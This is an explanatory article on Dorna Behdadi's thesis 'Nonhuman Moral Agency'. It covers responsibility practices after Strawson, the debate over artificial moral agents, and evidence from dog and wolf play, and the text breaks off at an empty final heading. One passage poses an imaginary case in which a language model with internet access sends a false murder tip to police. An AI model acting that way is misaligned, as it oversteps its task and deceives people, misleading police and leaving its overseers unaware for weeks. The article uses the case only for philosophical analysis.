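# Dorna Behdadi's Doctoral Thesis on Moral Agency in Animals and Artificial Intelligence

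## The thesis, its question and the idea of moral agency as participation

*Nonhuman Moral Agency* is a doctoral thesis by the philosopher Dorna Behdadi on whether animals and AI systems can be moral agents, meaning beings that can do right or wrong and are typically open to praise or blame for it. Behdadi argues that they are more likely candidates than most philosophers suppose. Behdadi defines a moral agent by its competence to take part in the social practices through which members of a group hold one another responsible, rather than by free will and deliberate reflection. Behdadi adds that recognizing animals or machines as moral agents could change moral and legal life considerably, so people should weigh the consequences before granting or withholding the status.

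### The thesis and its four papers

Behdadi wrote the thesis in practical philosophy at the University of Gothenburg. Its subtitle describes it as a "practice-focused exploration" of moral agency in animals and AI. The 201-page book was published on 5 December 2023 as number 41 in the series Acta Philosophica Gothoburgensia, and Behdadi defended it on 12 January 2024. The examiners were Barbro Fröding of KTH in Stockholm, Sven Nyholm of LMU Munich and Susana Monsó of UNED in Madrid, according to the University of Gothenburg's announcement, *Nonhuman Moral Agency* (2024). Behdadi also has a background in zoology and ethology, and now works on responsibility in interactions between humans and AI, according to their Umeå University staff page, *Dorna Behdadi*.

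The thesis, *Nonhuman Moral Agency*, collects four papers, two of which had already appeared in journals. In "A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency" (*Minds and Machines*, 2020), Behdadi and Christian Munthe propose that philosophers stop asking whether machines meet the conditions of agency and instead ask how far people should include them in responsibility practices. Behdadi's "A Practice-Focused Case for Animal Moral Agency" (*Journal of Applied Philosophy*, 2021) uses the social play of dogs and wolves to argue for animal moral agency. Papers III and IV, "The Moral Claimant Account of Moral Agency" and "Moral Patiency Grounds Partial Moral Agency", were under submission at the time of the defence, and the university's newer archive record still lists both as submitted.

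That record is probably out of date for Paper III. Behdadi (2024), in *Blame as participant anger*, defends the idea of a "moral claimant", a being that can blame others even if nobody can fairly blame it. The idea matches the title of Paper III, and the argument matches the abstract of an unpublished manuscript that Behdadi posted on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers. *Philosophical Psychology* received the article on 11 March 2024, two months after the defence, and put it online on 18 August. Behdadi does not mention the thesis in the article, and Paper III had already been submitted to a journal by 2023, so the article is best treated as a reworked version of Paper III rather than the same text.

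Paper IV seems to exist only as a preprint. In late 2025, Umeå University's *Dorna Behdadi* page listed the 2024 article but no published version of Paper IV. The preprint's title, *Moral Patiency Partially Grounds Moral Agency*, moves the word "partial" from its position in the thesis version, which changes the meaning. In the thesis version, being a moral patient is enough for some moral agency, while the preprint title suggests that it is only one of several grounds. The argument fits the older title better, since Behdadi concludes that we have reasons to ascribe some moral agency to every moral patient.

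The thesis's abstract and Swedish summary outline the theory that connects its four papers, and the 2021 paper on animals explains it in detail.

### Agents, patients and inner abilities

Behdadi defines a moral patient as a being that matters morally in its own right, or whose interests do, and that moral agents can therefore wrong. Young children and dogs are the standard examples of patients who are not agents. Someone who kicks a dog wrongs it. If the dog bites, most philosophers will say that it caused harm but did nothing wrong.

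This verdict has a long history. In *Animal Normativity*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fitzpatrick (2026) describes the idea that only humans live in a world of right and wrong as a near-constant of Western philosophy since Aristotle. Research on the social lives of animals has weakened this idea in recent decades, though several philosophers who have given up other claims of human uniqueness still accept it. Fitzpatrick also notes that the dispute is as much about concepts as about animals, and in the thesis Behdadi tries to advance it by changing the concept of moral agency.

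Behdadi wants to replace the capacity-focused concept of moral agency, on which a being is a moral agent because of what goes on inside it. A common version, as Behdadi states it, holds that a being is a moral agent if and only if it can understand, reflect on and evaluate its own and others' actions, omissions or character. Other versions require a being to form moral judgments, to resist immediate impulses, or to feel concern and remorse. In *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, Simoneau-Gilbert (2025) divides the capacities usually required of animals into epistemic capacities and capacities for self-control.

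The argument against animals being moral agents is that moral agency requires this kind of reflection, which animals lack. A dog that has chewed up the newspaper may cringe when its owner comes in, and the owner sees guilt. The sceptic invokes Morgan's Canon, a rule in animal psychology that favours the simplest mental explanation of a behaviour, and replies that the dog has merely learned to associate shredded paper with scolding. Defenders of animals have mostly answered by making the requirements for moral agency less demanding, or by proposing a lesser, intermediate or species-specific kind. Behdadi objects that these answers leave open whether an animal would be a moral agent in the same sense as a human being.

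The argument against machines is similar, but it often appeals to free will or consciousness instead of reflection. A capacity-focused approach does not have to exclude animals or machines, however. Jen Semler, in *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*, requires four capacities (action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding) and argues that a being could have all four without being conscious. So the approach excludes animals and machines only when combined with a demanding list of capacities and a low estimate of their abilities. This weakens one motive for abandoning the approach, since someone who favors machine agency could accept it and dispute which capacities are required.

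### Strawson on resentment

Behdadi's alternative starts from P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). Philosophers at the time were arguing over whether anyone could deserve blame if earlier events fixed everything people do, as determinism holds. Strawson looked instead at what holding someone responsible consists of in ordinary life. He found a family of emotional responses, the reactive attitudes. Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, defines these as responses to the good, ill or indifferent will that people show towards each other and themselves. People feel resentment or gratitude at how others treat them, indignation on someone else's behalf, and guilt or shame about their own conduct.

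A scene in Behdadi's 2024 article shows how one person can blame another, who admits fault, and how they can settle the matter without speaking. A person is waiting in line at a food stand when a stranger pushes through and steps hard on their foot. The person groans and glares. The stranger turns round, looks surprised, lowers their head, grits their teeth and holds up both palms. The first person's face softens, and they go back to waiting for lunch.

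The glare is a response to the pain and to what Strawson calls quality of will, here the stranger's apparent lack of regard for the people in line. It presupposes an expectation that others will show such regard. If someone had shoved the stranger from behind, the foot would hurt just as much, but the resentment would no longer be warranted. The shove is an excuse, which removes blame for one act without changing the stranger's standing as a responsible person. Ignorance and lack of intention can excuse an act in the same way.

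Suppose instead that a two-year-old trod on the foot. The person in line might move the child aside or look for a parent, but resentment would be out of place even if the child did it deliberately. This is an exemption, which applies to the being, whereas an excuse applies to the act. Behdadi holds that only an exemption implies a lack of moral agency, and counts being under the influence of a psychotic drug as an excuse. Strawson grouped "he wasn't himself" with "he's only a child", but Behdadi's classification suits the thesis better because it separates agents who are temporarily not themselves from beings who stand outside the practice altogether.

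We can take two stances towards others. We take the participant stance when we see someone as a party to moral relationships and a fit target of reactive attitudes. We take the objective stance when we see a being as something, in Strawson's words, "to be managed, handled, cured or trained; perhaps simply to be avoided". The objective stance does not have to be cruel. A good nurse may take it towards a delirious patient, and on the usual view it is compatible with full moral concern for the patient's welfare.

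Strawson uses these distinctions to answer the determinist. Even if determinism is true, it does not follow that every injury is an accident, or that every adult is in the position of a small child. Determinism therefore provides neither a general excuse nor a general exemption, and Strawson thought that human beings could not give up the reactive attitudes altogether anyway. If humans can be held responsible before the free will problem is settled, then the claim that a dog or a program has no free will is a poor reason for ruling it out as a moral agent.

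Strawson did not draw that conclusion himself. *Responsibility and the Exclusion of Neurodivergent People* (2024), an essay on the site Biopolitical Philosophy, lists those he exempted, including young children and people with compulsions or "insanity", and extends the list to cats and dogs. According to the essay, the standard justification for these exemptions is that such beings lack the capacity to participate in interpersonal relationships. On this justification, participation still depends on a capacity, so Behdadi has to show that some animals or machines have it.

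The emotional picture of blame is also contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) sets out George Sher's objection that we can blame Nero for burning Rome without feeling anything about it. On a rival view, blame is essentially a judgment that someone acted badly and is responsible for it. Gary Watson replies that this would make us "moral clerks", who record faults from a distance when we ought to be involved in them as participants. The dispute matters for Behdadi because if blame is essentially a judgment, a being without moral concepts cannot blame anyone, and the case for animals becomes much harder. If blame is an emotion with a social function, we can at least look for signs of it in a dog.

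### Three models of a responsibility practice

McGeer (2014) finds three strands in Strawson's essay: a naturalism about human attitudes, a pragmatism that stresses the everyday practice of holding people responsible, and a consequentialism. Behdadi draws mainly on the pragmatic strand and defines a moral responsibility practice as the whole pattern of responsibility-related attitudes in a social group, including the group's ways of excusing and exempting. Because the definition refers to a social group, it allows for many such practices, and it does not require the group to be human. Behdadi fills in this pattern using the work of three philosophers who wrote about human beings.

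Michael McKenna compares responsibility to a conversation. An action has meaning because it expresses the quality of the agent's will, and blame is a reply to it. The person blamed can continue the conversation with an excuse, a justification, an acknowledgment or an apology. In the food line, the stranger opens the exchange by stepping on someone's foot, that person replies with a glare, and the stranger raises their palms to account for themselves. McKenna exempts those who cannot understand what others convey through reactive attitudes and those who cannot hold others responsible. He thinks the two abilities depend on each other, much as speaking and understanding do in a competent speaker of a language. In later work on toddlers and dogs, Behdadi challenges this claim.

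Manuel Vargas adds an account of what the exchange is for. He describes a "responsibility system" of practices, attitudes and judgments that helps people to govern themselves by moral considerations. Blame brings its target harms such as rebuke, stigma or the loss of company, while praise brings admiration and makes others wish to associate with the person praised. At first these are external reasons to behave. Over time people internalise the norms, following them for their own sake and enforcing them on others. Vargas's model explains how a being could become a moral agent through treatment by others, which a list of capacities alone does not make clear.

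Maureen Sie compares moral life to traffic. Experienced drivers and cyclists pay little attention to the rules they follow until something goes wrong, such as a collision, and Sie thinks people follow moral norms in the same way. They hold each other responsible when somebody fails to meet an expectation. Blame, indignation and the reasons people then exchange serve as "road-marks" that show others which moves and excuses the group accepts. Of the three models, this one most weakens the case for requiring reflection, since it is odd to make deliberation a condition of moral agency if humans conduct most of their own moral lives without it. However, Sie's model does involve giving and asking for reasons after a collision, and a sceptic can fairly object that animals cannot take part in this exchange. Behdadi therefore needs animal signals that serve the same function as reasons, and looks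 for them in canid play.

All three philosophers exempt some humans, such as young children or people with certain mental incapacities. Behdadi keeps the idea of exemption but treats who is exempt as a question open to evidence.

### What participation takes

From these models Behdadi extracts a set of dispositions that participation in a moral responsibility practice implies:

- The participant recognises norms, and so has expectations about how others and it itself will behave.
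- It internalises them, and does not merely calculate what it can get away with.
- It reacts when someone breaks them. The reaction may be verbal, but avoiding the offender counts as blame too, and seeking someone's company can count as praise.
- It understands such reactions when others direct them at it, and answers intelligibly, for instance by acknowledging the breach or making an excuse.

A being is a moral agent to the extent that it participates, so agency comes in degrees. An agent can occasionally be excused, but on the 2021 account a being that is totally exempt from praise and blame is not an agent.

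Behdadi states the central claim inconsistently. In the 2021 paper, a being is a moral agent in virtue of being a participant. In the abstract of *Nonhuman Moral Agency*, and again in the 2024 article, moral agency is the competence to participate. The two versions differ in their implications when a group excludes someone. Imagine a society that manages its slaves by force and never resents or thanks them. If agency requires actual participation in that society's practice, the slaves lack agency there because their masters are unjust, which is an unwelcome result. The competence version avoids it, since the slaves could participate if anyone let them.

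But a competence belongs to an individual, so Behdadi's view is closer to the capacity-focused approach than the two labels suggest. The remaining difference is how each arrives at its list of abilities. Behdadi rejects capacities that philosophers specify independently of any practice, and starts from what people do when they hold each other responsible. An observer can look for the resulting abilities in how a being deals with others, and none requires the being to examine its principles or put them into words.

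## Machines: the 2020 paper with Christian Munthe and what the thesis adds

Behdadi drew up that set of dispositions in 2021, a year after publishing on machines with Christian Munthe. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) contains no definition of moral agency and mainly concludes that philosophers can do without one. Behdadi and Munthe reached that conclusion by reviewing the debate over artificial moral agents, meaning machines or programs that count as moral agents, which they found stuck between two lists of conditions.

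### Two lists of conditions

The philosopher Deborah Johnson defends what Behdadi and Munthe call the standard view. On her account, from 2006, an entity acts as a moral agent when:

1. it causes a physical event with its body;
2. it has an internal state, consisting of its own desires, beliefs and other mental states about the world, that amounts to a reason for acting;
3. that internal state directly causes the event;
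4. the event has some morally important effect.

Behdadi and Munthe set aside the requirement that an act have a morally important effect, since it concerns the act and not the kind of being that performs it. Johnson argues that machines aren't moral agents because they have no desires or beliefs that could cause what they do. A computer's output has causes, but nobody can explain it by what the computer wanted, so Johnson counts it as behaviour rather than action.

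Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 for a "mind-less morality". They observe that any list of conditions for moral agency depends on how much detail of the human case one keeps, which they call the level of abstraction. If one keeps a lot of detail, only something very like an adult human can meet the conditions. With less detail, they think, three conditions remain. The entity must interact with its environment (interactivity). It must be able to change itself and its interactions without immediate influence from outside (independence). It must also be able to change how it does this in light of earlier results (adaptability). Floridi and Sanders called independence "autonomy", but Behdadi and Munthe replaced the word because philosophers usually mean much more by it than freedom from direct human control.

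The three conditions are undemanding. A mail filter that retrains itself every night on the day's mistakes plausibly meets them all. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) calls such proposals revisionist and objects that their defenders often do not explain why the concept of moral agency needs revising.

Floridi and Sanders change the concept of moral agency because nobody can look directly into another mind. People ascribe moral agency from what they observe, so a condition that no one can check seems to serve no purpose. Linda Johansson starts from the same fact but accepts that moral agency requires desires and beliefs, and perhaps consciousness. She holds that we should treat anything that shows the usual outward signs of these as if it had them. A machine that behaves like a moral agent would then be one for practical purposes. If Johansson is right,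 Floridi and Sanders don't need to change the concept, because people can keep the demanding version and continue to ascribe agency by observation.

### Consciousness, reason and the designed machine

Those who think a moral agent must be conscious argue that competent moral judgment requires compassion and a conscious grasp of values, and that blame is pointless if its target cannot feel shame or remorse. Behdadi and Munthe notice that consciousness matters in these arguments only as a requirement for something else, moral competence in the first and responsibility in the second. They think both could consist in dispositions, which a machine can have. They also see little support for the common assumption that no machine could be conscious.

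Behdadi and Munthe treat rationality in the same way. Johnson's requirement that an agent have desires and beliefs amounts to a familiar account of practical reason, in which a being forms goals, gathers facts, weighs them and carries out its decision. If these are dispositions to respond to circumstances, then stock-trading systems and AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, already seem to qualify within their own domains. Some philosophers therefore also require moral understanding. Duncan Purves and colleagues hold that a robot could make moral decisions as good as a human's without making them for the right reasons. Behdadi and Munthe reply that this begs the question unless someone shows independently why a machine could not have practical wisdom.

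Much depends on that "if", and Johnson has no reason to grant that a belief is only a disposition. Behdadi and Munthe concede in a footnote that her view and Floridi and Sanders's remain incompatible over consciousness. This substantive disagreement counts against the paper's later suggestion that many participants in the debate are less at odds than they suppose.

Participants in the debate have mostly ignored the dispute over determinism when discussing free will. They assume that humans have free will and ask whether a machine could be the source of what it does. Johnson thinks it could not, because a computer remains a product of human decisions however independently it behaves, and any purposes it has come from its designers.

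The reply is that genes and upbringing program human beings too. Thomas Powers compares a child's DNA to software and hardware that the parents supply, and its upbringing to instructions from outside. Floridi and Sanders add that much software has no single designer with clear intentions, since teams assemble it from parts of uncertain origin and other programs write some of it. Behdadi and Munthe conclude that any condition strict enough to exclude every designed thing will also exclude humans, and that machines will be hard to exclude with a condition humans can meet.

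The comparison with parents is inexact because parents do not normally choose their child's genes and cannot retrain the child as an adult, whereas a developer can do something close to both. But if a woman's parents had chosen all her genes, she would still be responsible for a theft she committed at forty. We would hesitate to blame her only if her parents could still adjust her motives whenever they liked. So the designer's continuing control matters, not the fact of design, and that control is a better reason to hold the designer partly responsible than to deny that a machine could ever be an agent.

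### Who answers for a machine

Responsibility is hard to share out. Michael and Susan Anderson hold that a machine can act rightly, and justify its choice by citing an ethical principle, without being responsible for anything. Floridi and Sanders count a program as a possible source of evil, but they would censure or modify it rather than blame it.

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that if a machine learns as it goes, its makers and operators cannot predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame them. If nobody can blame the machine either, no one is responsible for the wrong. Philosophers call this the responsibility gap. Some would close it by spreading responsibility over designers, users and investors, while Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens would let a human agree to take responsibility. Behdadi and Munthe object that blame does not transfer so easily if it depends on what people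 deserve. For example, if a mother offers to answer for her adult son's fraud, he is still just as guilty.

Other philosophers would hold machines responsible without calling them agents, because blaming them might serve a social purpose. Behdadi and Munthe ask whether we should also blame infants if that were useful.

Behdadi and Munthe also argue, as a precaution, that it is better to treat something as a moral agent when it is not one than to exclude a real one. This is the weakest argument in the paper. Precaution makes sense for moral patients, because wrongly excluding an animal can mean ignoring its suffering. It is less clear what an artificial agent would lose if nobody blamed it, and wrongly including a program has drawbacks too, since it gives the firm that built the program something else to blame. The argument also assumes that some entities are "in fact" moral agents, whatever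 people decide, which is a question they want philosophers to leave alone.

### The normative approach and the demarcation problem

After their review, Behdadi and Munthe doubt that participants in the debate share a single concept of moral agency. Philosophers had introduced "quasi responsibility", "surrogate agency" and "virtual" moral agency, among other things, but these did little to help anyone decide what to do about an actual machine. Behdadi and Munthe therefore propose asking how, and how far, people should include machines in the practices where humans normally take one another to be moral agents, instead of asking what moral agency requires. They think one could settle this without using the term "moral agent". Consciousness, rationality and independence can still matter, but as considerations for or against including a machine in a particular practice.

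The answer may differ from machine to machine. Sven Nyholm suggests that machines that collaborate with people share agency and responsibility with them. John Sullins compares robots to dogs that people breed and train for particular jobs. For very advanced systems, Behdadi and Munthe prefer a comparison with children, whom adults hold responsible for more as they grow up. How far to go depends on how the value of the machine's work compares with the harm it could do and the effects on human relationships. A military system, for example, may be useful only if it is dangerously independent.

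Any rule for inclusion then faces what Behdadi and Munthe call the demarcation problem. A rule that keeps machines out may also exclude some humans who belong in the practice, and loosening it to include them may let in machines that do not belong. A rule requiring a capacity for remorse would exclude chatbots, if they feel nothing, but also some people with psychopathy, whom courts generally hold responsible. If the rule required only the ability to explain oneself when challenged, chatbots would get in. Behdadi and Munthe are unsure how serious the problem is, and they allow that excluding some humans who now count as agents might be justified. The problem is less serious if inclusion comes in degrees, because a group can expect an apology from someone without being prepared to punish them.

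An imaginary case shows how the two lists and the normative question differ. A company tests a language model with live internet access, and the model sends a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website. The company takes weeks to notice, and the police complain about the delay.

On Johnson's view the model has done nothing wrong, because it has no beliefs or desires of its own and so cannot have lied. Floridi and Sanders could well count it as the source of a wrong. It interacted with a live website and took a step its makers did not intend, but whether it is adaptable depends on the level of abstraction. Within a single task a model adjusts to the results of its earlier steps, but its parameters stay fixed until someone retrains it. The police could not work out from any of this whom to complain to.

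The normative question is how far the model should take part in the practice of answering for false reports. Only the company can explain the delay, and it can also cut off the model's internet access during tests. Blaming the model would achieve little, because even if it apologized fluently, its next session would be no different unless the company retrained it or gave it a memory of the episode. Blaming it could also take pressure off the company. These are good reasons to leave the model out, but they depend partly on what the model can do, namely whether it can take in a rebuke and act differently afterwards.

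### Choosing without a theory of agency

Semler doubts that anyone can avoid such appeals to capacities. Semler agrees that writers on artificial agency often talk past one another, but concludes that philosophers should clarify the concept instead of abandoning it. One step is to distinguish beings whose actions can be wrong from beings who can bear responsibility for their actions. This distinction allows for a machine that does wrong without deserving blame, and removes some of the confusion Behdadi and Munthe complained of.

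Semler is also wary of using relationships to determine who is a moral agent. People might include a robot because it is cute, and companies have an incentive to make robots cute. People think more highly of pigs now that more people keep them as pets, but Semler argues that these relationships only revealed capacities that pigs already had. Likewise, someone who bonds with a voice on the telephone will reconsider on learning that it is automated. These examples are effective against philosophers who base moral standing on relationships, but not against Behdadi and Munthe, who ask which machines people *should* include rather than which ones people like.

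Another of Semler's objections does apply to Behdadi and Munthe. If including a machine is a choice, it shouldn't be arbitrary, and anyone who gives reasons for it will have to point to a relevant difference between those included and those excluded. Otherwise those already included could exclude a being that meets every standard they apply to themselves. Behdadi and Munthe can accept this, since they still allow the old criteria as considerations. But then their approach is a way of choosing criteria, by asking what a practice is for and what someone must be able to do for it to work. That is more modest than giving up the question of what moral agency requires, and easier to defend.

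Semler's own results also suggest that a theory of agency can be useful in practice. Semler argues that artificial moral agents are possible in principle, but that existing AI systems lack mental states and have only minimal moral competence. Semler concludes that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to them, even if their outputs are accurate, because this replaces moral action with mere behaviour. The assessment of their competence dates from January 2025 and would need repeating for newer models. Still, Semler's argument leads to a definite recommendation, which Behdadi and Munthe thought the traditional debate could not provide.

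In *How to build nice robots*, a doctoral thesis from Lund, Stenseke (2025) tries to combine two approaches to moral agency. On a capacities-first view, one decides which abilities matter and then checks who has them. On a practice-first view, one starts from the expectations in a particular social setting and works back to the abilities they require. Stenseke cites Behdadi's thesis as an example of a practice-oriented approach. The two methods can give opposite answers. Slaves had the abilities that moral agency requires, yet their societies refused to recognise them as agents. Users might recognise an AI companion as an agent even if it lacks those abilities.

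Stenseke's solution is that abilities and practices shape each other through evolution, cultural history, and a person's upbringing and everyday dealings. This is plausible as an explanation of how moral agency develops. It also helps explain why our dealings with machines give so little guidance so far, since Stenseke thinks they are not yet stable or regular enough to produce norms that apply widely. But when abilities and practices conflict, someone still has to decide which should give way. In the case of slavery, the practice clearly should have given way, which favours Semler.

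### What the thesis changes

In the Swedish summary of the thesis, Behdadi still recommends treating the moral agency of animals and machines as an "ought" question instead of a purely theoretical "is" question. But the thesis also defines moral agency as a competence, and whether a being has a competence is an "is" question. The two positions are compatible if the definition determines which beings could take part, and whether people should treat them as participants, and on what terms, depends on the likely consequences. On this reading, a competent machine that everyone ignored would still be a moral agent, so Semler's complaint about arbitrary insiders is much weaker. But it also means that Behdadi can no longer do without a view of what agency is.

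Behdadi claims that moral agency in animals and AI is more plausible than philosophers assume, but the claim has less support for AI. Behdadi and Munthe show at most that the usual objections to artificial agents are weak. They do not show that any machine recognises norms, internalises them and responds to blame, which is the sort of evidence Behdadi later looks for in dogs and wolves. Language models would give mixed results. A model can acknowledge a breach and offer an articulate excuse, but if it abandons a norm when a user rephrases a request, it has probably not internalised that norm.

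Behdadi's later work on blame raises a further difficulty. In an abstract on PhilPeople, Behdadi describes blaming someone as having an emotion episode that conveys something to them. If that is right, a machine without emotions might be able to respond to blame but could not blame anyone, so it would be at best a partial participant.

Behdadi has kept working on both sides of the problem since the thesis. Their staff page at Umeå University lists the cognitive underpinnings of moral agency, including sympathy and responsiveness to norms, among their interests, so they are still interested in the "is" question. An article for *AI & Society*, written with Lowie Vanfleteren and David Sundemo, is closer to the practical approach of the 2020 paper. The three examine the ethical risks of MonitAir, an AI system for remotely monitoring patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According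 to the abstract on PhilPeople, such adaptive systems are entering routine care while their ethical implications "remain underexamined at the level of specific, situated use cases".

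## Dogs and wolves at play: the case for animal moral agency

Behdadi has much more evidence to offer for animals than for machines, most of it from other researchers' observations of dogs at play. The 2021 paper on animals has a short main argument:

1. An entity is a moral agent if it participates in a moral responsibility practice.
2. Canids, the family that includes dogs, wolves and coyotes, participate in such practices.
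3. So canids are moral agents.

The first premise is the theory of agency as participation, which Behdadi takes from work on humans. Behdadi defends the second by analogy. Canid play seems to have most of the elements of human responsibility practices, so canids probably have such practices too.

Behdadi chooses dogs and wolves over apes, although people readily credit primates with advanced minds. The dog family's line separated from ours almost 100 million years ago, and Behdadi wants to compare species by what they do, not by how closely they are related. Play has also been studied more in dogs and wolves than in most other animals, and many people already praise and blame their dogs.

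Play is useful to the argument because it consists largely of biting, chasing and growling, so each animal has to keep the other convinced that it is not attacking. Behdadi quotes Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, who suggest that animals may also apply the rules they learn in play when they share food, groom and defend resources. If they do not, the argument shows at most that animals have a practice confined to play.

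### What canids do when they play

A dog that wants to play makes a "play bow", crouching on its forelegs with its hindquarters up. If the other dog is looking away, it first barks, bumps or paws to get attention, and it uses stronger signals the more distracted the other dog is. Often it then pauses, perhaps to see whether the signal has got through. Behdadi does not match this behaviour to any one part of human blame or praise, but it suggests that dogs adjust their signals to an audience, as any moral exchange would require. The other behaviours do have proposed human counterparts:

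| Canid behaviour | Behdadi's human counterpart |
|---|---|
| Rolling over or acting the weaker animal (role reversal); biting less hard than one could (self-handicapping) | Trust or praise |
| Stopping, cocking the head and squinting when a playmate is too rough | Moral address, a demand for some account of what happened |
| A bow from the animal that was too rough | Explanation, acknowledgment or excuse |
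| Avoiding or chasing off cheats, such as animals that invite play and then attack | Blame |
| Peaceful contact with an opponent after a fight (reconciliation) | Remorse or a request for forgiveness |
| Crouching, lowering the ears and looking away (appeasement) | Apology or remorse |
| Friendly contact between a bystander and the victim | Consolation |
| Mild treatment of juveniles that break the rules | Exemption |

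A dog avoiding a playmate that cheats looks much like a human avoiding a cheat, but the dog may simply be avoiding painful bites. Role reversal and self-handicapping are more promising, because an animal that does either makes itself vulnerable and so seems to expect its playmate to keep to the rules. Behdadi takes both as signs of something like norms of fairness.

Some observations of wolves and dogs do not fit this well. In *Play Behavior in Wolves*, Essler, Cafazzo and colleagues (2016) watched wolf puppies play with each other and with adults to test the "50:50 rule", the idea that the stronger animal holds back so that neither dominates. The adults handicapped themselves significantly less than the puppies did and made significantly more offensive moves. *Unveiling the 'secret' of play in dogs (Canis lupus familiaris)* reports on 203 play sessions filmed in an off-leash dog park in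 Palermo. Play was very one-sided, as much between familiar dogs as between strangers, but the more one-sided sessions were shorter. Dogs may penalise unfair play by leaving, or the dominated dog may just stop enjoying itself.

Leniency towards juveniles matters especially for a theory that starts from Strawson, since it suggests that canids distinguish animals that can be held responsible for a bite from those that cannot. Simoneau-Gilbert finds similar tolerance among chimpanzees, including towards the odd behaviour of Knuckles, a chimpanzee with cerebral palsy at a sanctuary in Florida. But Simoneau-Gilbert also notes simpler explanations. Adults may be responding to a youngster's size or clumsiness, or tolerating the young without considering what they can be expected to know. Exemption in Strawson's sense requires that adults would have blamed another adult for the same act, so the best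 evidence would come from comparing how one dog responds to the same bite from a puppy and from an adult.

### Jethro, Zeke and the play bow

Behdadi's main example is a pair of dogs, Jethro and Zeke, that Bekoff and the philosopher Jessica Pierce describe. When Jethro bit Zeke too hard, play stopped for a moment. Jethro then bowed, and they went on playing. Bekoff and Pierce think Jethro was apologising, and that Zeke had to trust the bow before play could resume.

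In Behdadi's analysis, Zeke's pause signals to Jethro that the bite fell short of what Zeke expected and calls for a response. Jethro responds with a bow, which means roughly that he was only playing and did not mean to hurt. Zeke accepts this by continuing to play. The sequence has the same structure as the silent exchange between strangers in a food line: a breach, a protest, an excuse and a settlement. Behdadi also describes Zeke cocking his head in surprise, a detail that is not in the passage the paper quotes from Bekoff and Pierce.

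Whether the bow is an excuse depends on what bows generally do. Bekoff found in 1995 that bows clarify playful intent before or after moves that another dog could easily misread, such as biting and shaking the head. This was the only study of the question until Byosiere, Espinosa and Smuts published *Investigating the function of play bows in adult pet dogs* in 2016. They analysed what both dogs were doing immediately before and after a bow, sorting the actions into five types.

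The same researchers and two others applied the method to wolves aged roughly three to eight months and dogs aged two to five months. In *Investigating the Function of Play Bows in Dog and Wolf Puppies*, Byosiere, Espinosa and colleagues (2016) report that young dogs used bows much as adult dogs did, mostly after a brief pause and before a burst of very active play. Byosiere, Espinosa and Smith (2019) found that bows appeared to have a consistent function in dingo puppies too.

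This pattern suggests that a bow is mainly an invitation to start again. Jethro's bow also followed a pause, so it could have meant "let's go on" without any reference to the bite. Both readings could be true, since people also smooth over a clumsy moment by resuming the conversation, but only the excuse reading makes the bow a moral response. To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare pauses after a hard bite with pauses in which both dogs are just out of breath. The excuse reading would gain support if the dog that bit were especially likely to bow after a hard bite and its partner were less willing to resume without a bow. Behdadi cites the puppy study for the claim that play signals distinguish play from aggression, but does not discuss whether bows simply restart play.

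### The Function Argument

Similar behaviour can have very different causes. A parrot that says "sorry", for example, has not apologised. Behdadi therefore supports the analogy with the two-part "Function Argument".

The first is about evolution. Living in groups helps animals find food and defend themselves, but also brings competition and conflict. Humans and social canids face this problem in similar circumstances. Wolves cooperate, divide tasks and regulate who eats what, and African wild dogs take a kind of vote by sneezing. On Behdadi's account, human responsibility practices and the rules of canid play both solve the problem by promoting peace and cooperation.

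Second, Behdadi holds that both species achieve this through the same dispositions, which are those needed to participate in a responsibility practice and include the disposition to internalise norms.

The first part is plausible, but the second does not follow from it. Bats and bees both fly, but their wings evolved separately and work differently. The inference is harder to defend for canids than for chimpanzees, because one could argue that species as closely related as chimpanzees and humans probably produce similar behaviour in similar ways. The Function Argument therefore needs separate evidence that canids internalise norms.

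Behdadi notes that play seldom turns into a fight, even between animals of very different sizes or ages. A dog that followed the rules only out of fear would break them whenever its partner was too small to bite back. Since dogs rarely do this, Behdadi concludes that they come to follow the rules for their own sake, even if puppies first learn them by being bitten or chased off.

The conclusion is premature, because a small dog can always stop playing. *Back to the Future*, a review of research on the social behaviour of wolves, cites Held and Špinka's suggestion that play may produce pleasure through the body's opioids. If so, a large dog that enjoys the game has a reason to be gentle that doesn't depend on norms or fear. Simoneau-Gilbert similarly describes coyotes as holding back their bites to keep playing.

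Temperament is another explanation for why play rarely escalates. Behdadi's source for this claim is a study of dog parks, where owners are unlikely to bring their most aggressive animals. People have also bred dogs for thousands of years to be easy to live with. Coyotes have no such history, and Simoneau-Gilbert notes that their play is very competitive and can quickly become a real fight. What holds for pet dogs may therefore not hold for canids in general.

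Habit is the hardest explanation to rule out. A dog that lost playmates whenever it bit too hard as a puppy may still bite softly years later. But humans also acquire many norms this way, and it would be unfair to demand more of a dog than of a driver who stops at red lights without thinking. Unlike someone acting from habit alone, someone who has internalised a norm also minds when others break it. Behdadi points to canids' reactions to rule-breaking, but a dog that is bitten hard has reason to object even without a norm. It would be more telling if a dog shunned another after only seeing it bite a third.

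### Are the rules of play moral rules?

Even if dogs internalise the rules of play, those rules may not be moral. Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, says that dogs playing in a park follow tacit rules that "are not moral". Chess players also have rules, object to breaches and avoid cheats, yet moving a bishop like a knight is not morally wrong.

Behdadi does not answer this objection directly. When setting out the Function Argument, Behdadi writes that canids recognise "social norms", but a few pages later writes that they recognise "moral norms", without any argument in between. A note mentions Bekoff and Pierce's view that morality is behaviour that evolved to regulate life in groups. On that definition, any rule that keeps the peace is moral, including etiquette and perhaps traffic rules.

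A better answer would treat the rules separately. Bowing before play looks like a convention, since another signal would do as well. The rule against hurting one's partner protects the partner's welfare, and a human footballer who deliberately breaks an opponent's leg commits a moral wrong as well as a foul. Simoneau-Gilbert builds on this sort of case to argue that animals' expectations can be moral in content when they concern intentionally inflicted suffering. Canid play would then include a few moral rules among many conventions. Delon suggests a weaker view, that animals may be "normative without being moral".

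### Reasons and desert

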